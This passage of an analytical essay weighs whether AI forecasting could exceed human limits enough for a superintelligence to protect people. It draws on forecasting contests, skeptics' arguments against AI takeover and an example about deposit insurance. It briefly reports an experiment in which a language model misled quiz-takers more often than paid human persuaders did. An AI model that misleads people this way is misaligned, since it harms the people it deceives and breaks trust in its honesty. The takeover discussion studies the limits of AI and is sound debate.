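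*The copier line* gives some evidence for a ceiling. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price, and 442 of 527 did worse than if they had copied it. None demonstrably did better. But a market price combines many people's knowledge, so it is hard to beat even when it falls well short of the limit of what is predictable. AI Impacts suggests thinking of markets as "anti-inductive", because traders look for patterns and remove them by trading on them. If a superintelligence published better forecasts, the price would soon move in response, and the market would again look unbeatable.

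The bots' rapid rise makes it at least as plausible that they are overtaking the professionals as that they have reached a ceiling. They gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and a competitor that keeps improving will pass through a tie whether or not it is close to a ceiling. The further gain of about one point by summer is too small to show whether progress continued or stopped. If later and stronger models also stay nearly tied with the professionals for several seasons, the case for a ceiling will be much better.

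These contests hardly test the conditional forecasts needed to protect people. A health minister, for example, needs to know how many people would die if schools closed and how many would die if they stayed open. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement.

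Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. If closures usually happen in severe epidemics, many deaths may follow closures that didn't cause them. An AI could distinguish cause from correlation by forecasting every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, 1,024 in all, which is too many to ask of a person. The institute is testing this in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. They can't do that with a real epidemic, so a superintelligence's advice about one will be much harder to check.

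Forecasters also do badly on events with few precedents. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous math problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within that time.

### The skeptics' case

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) expect intelligence to help less at longer time horizons. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin at short horizons, but everyone's errors grow as the horizon lengthens, until even the best forecaster does no better than the rule. They imagine a company whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, competing with one that an AI runs entirely. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, because an elaborate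 strategy with many branches soon runs into events that nobody foresaw.

They use this reasoning to argue against an AI takeover, but it would also limit an AI that planned to keep the peace for a century. The Swedish test scores they cite support it only weakly. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, while those of companies with at least 250 scored about 0.85 above, almost as high as lawyers and judges. Running a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans, so this comparison is evidence against their reasoning. AI Impacts adds that finding the best simple rules for a chaotic situation is difficult, so intelligence may still help there.

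One reader of the essay commented that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, so the skeptics would have to rule out every such plan. This is a fair reply about a takeover, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants protection, because a protector has to deal with every serious threat.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that chance alone causes a large "irreducible error" in some tasks, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and object that being persuaded in published tests means giving up little or nothing, such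 as a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls these predictions already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, since a tie with a team of professionals fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although they would have to explain why models that improved so quickly should stop there. On persuasion, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported a 2025 experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence them. A language model misled them more often than human persuaders did, even though the human persuaders were offered money to succeed. But the sums were small and the human persuaders had no special training, so the experiment doesn't settle the question either.

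### Small advantages, secret forecasts and incentives

Critics of these arguments reply that a small advantage adds up over many decisions. Someone who answers 52 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing gets 50, has about an 89 percent chance of being right more often than wrong over 1,000 questions. A trader or a general who makes many separate decisions can benefit from this. The advantage helps far less with a single decision about a possible nuclear war, where 52 percent accuracy is hardly better than guessing.

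The forecaster can also avoid feedback by keeping forecasts private. A central bank that learns of a likely bank run can quietly prepare extra cash. But acting on a forecast can reveal it, and depositors who see armored trucks arriving may guess that the bank expects a run. Secrecy also means that residents can't flee a predicted danger and outsiders can't check the forecaster's record.

A powerful actor can go further and change people's incentives so that their individual choices matter less. After a wave of bank runs, the United States introduced deposit insurance in 1934. Depositors no longer had a reason to rush to the bank on hearing a rumor, which removed the fixed point at 100 percent. About 4,000 banks had failed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Other reforms and the economic recovery also contributed to the drop. Deposit insurance did not require anyone to predict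 when a particular bank's depositors would panic.

Governing people with rules resembles controlling an unstable physical process, except that people adapt to the controls. Deposit insurance, for example, gave depositors little reason to avoid reckless lenders, which helped cause the failure of about 1,000 American savings and loan associations between 1986 and 1995. A superintelligence might well have foreseen this problem, since economists had warned of it. But it would have to keep watching for new responses to each rule, and it would need the power to change the rules, which people may have good reasons not to give it.
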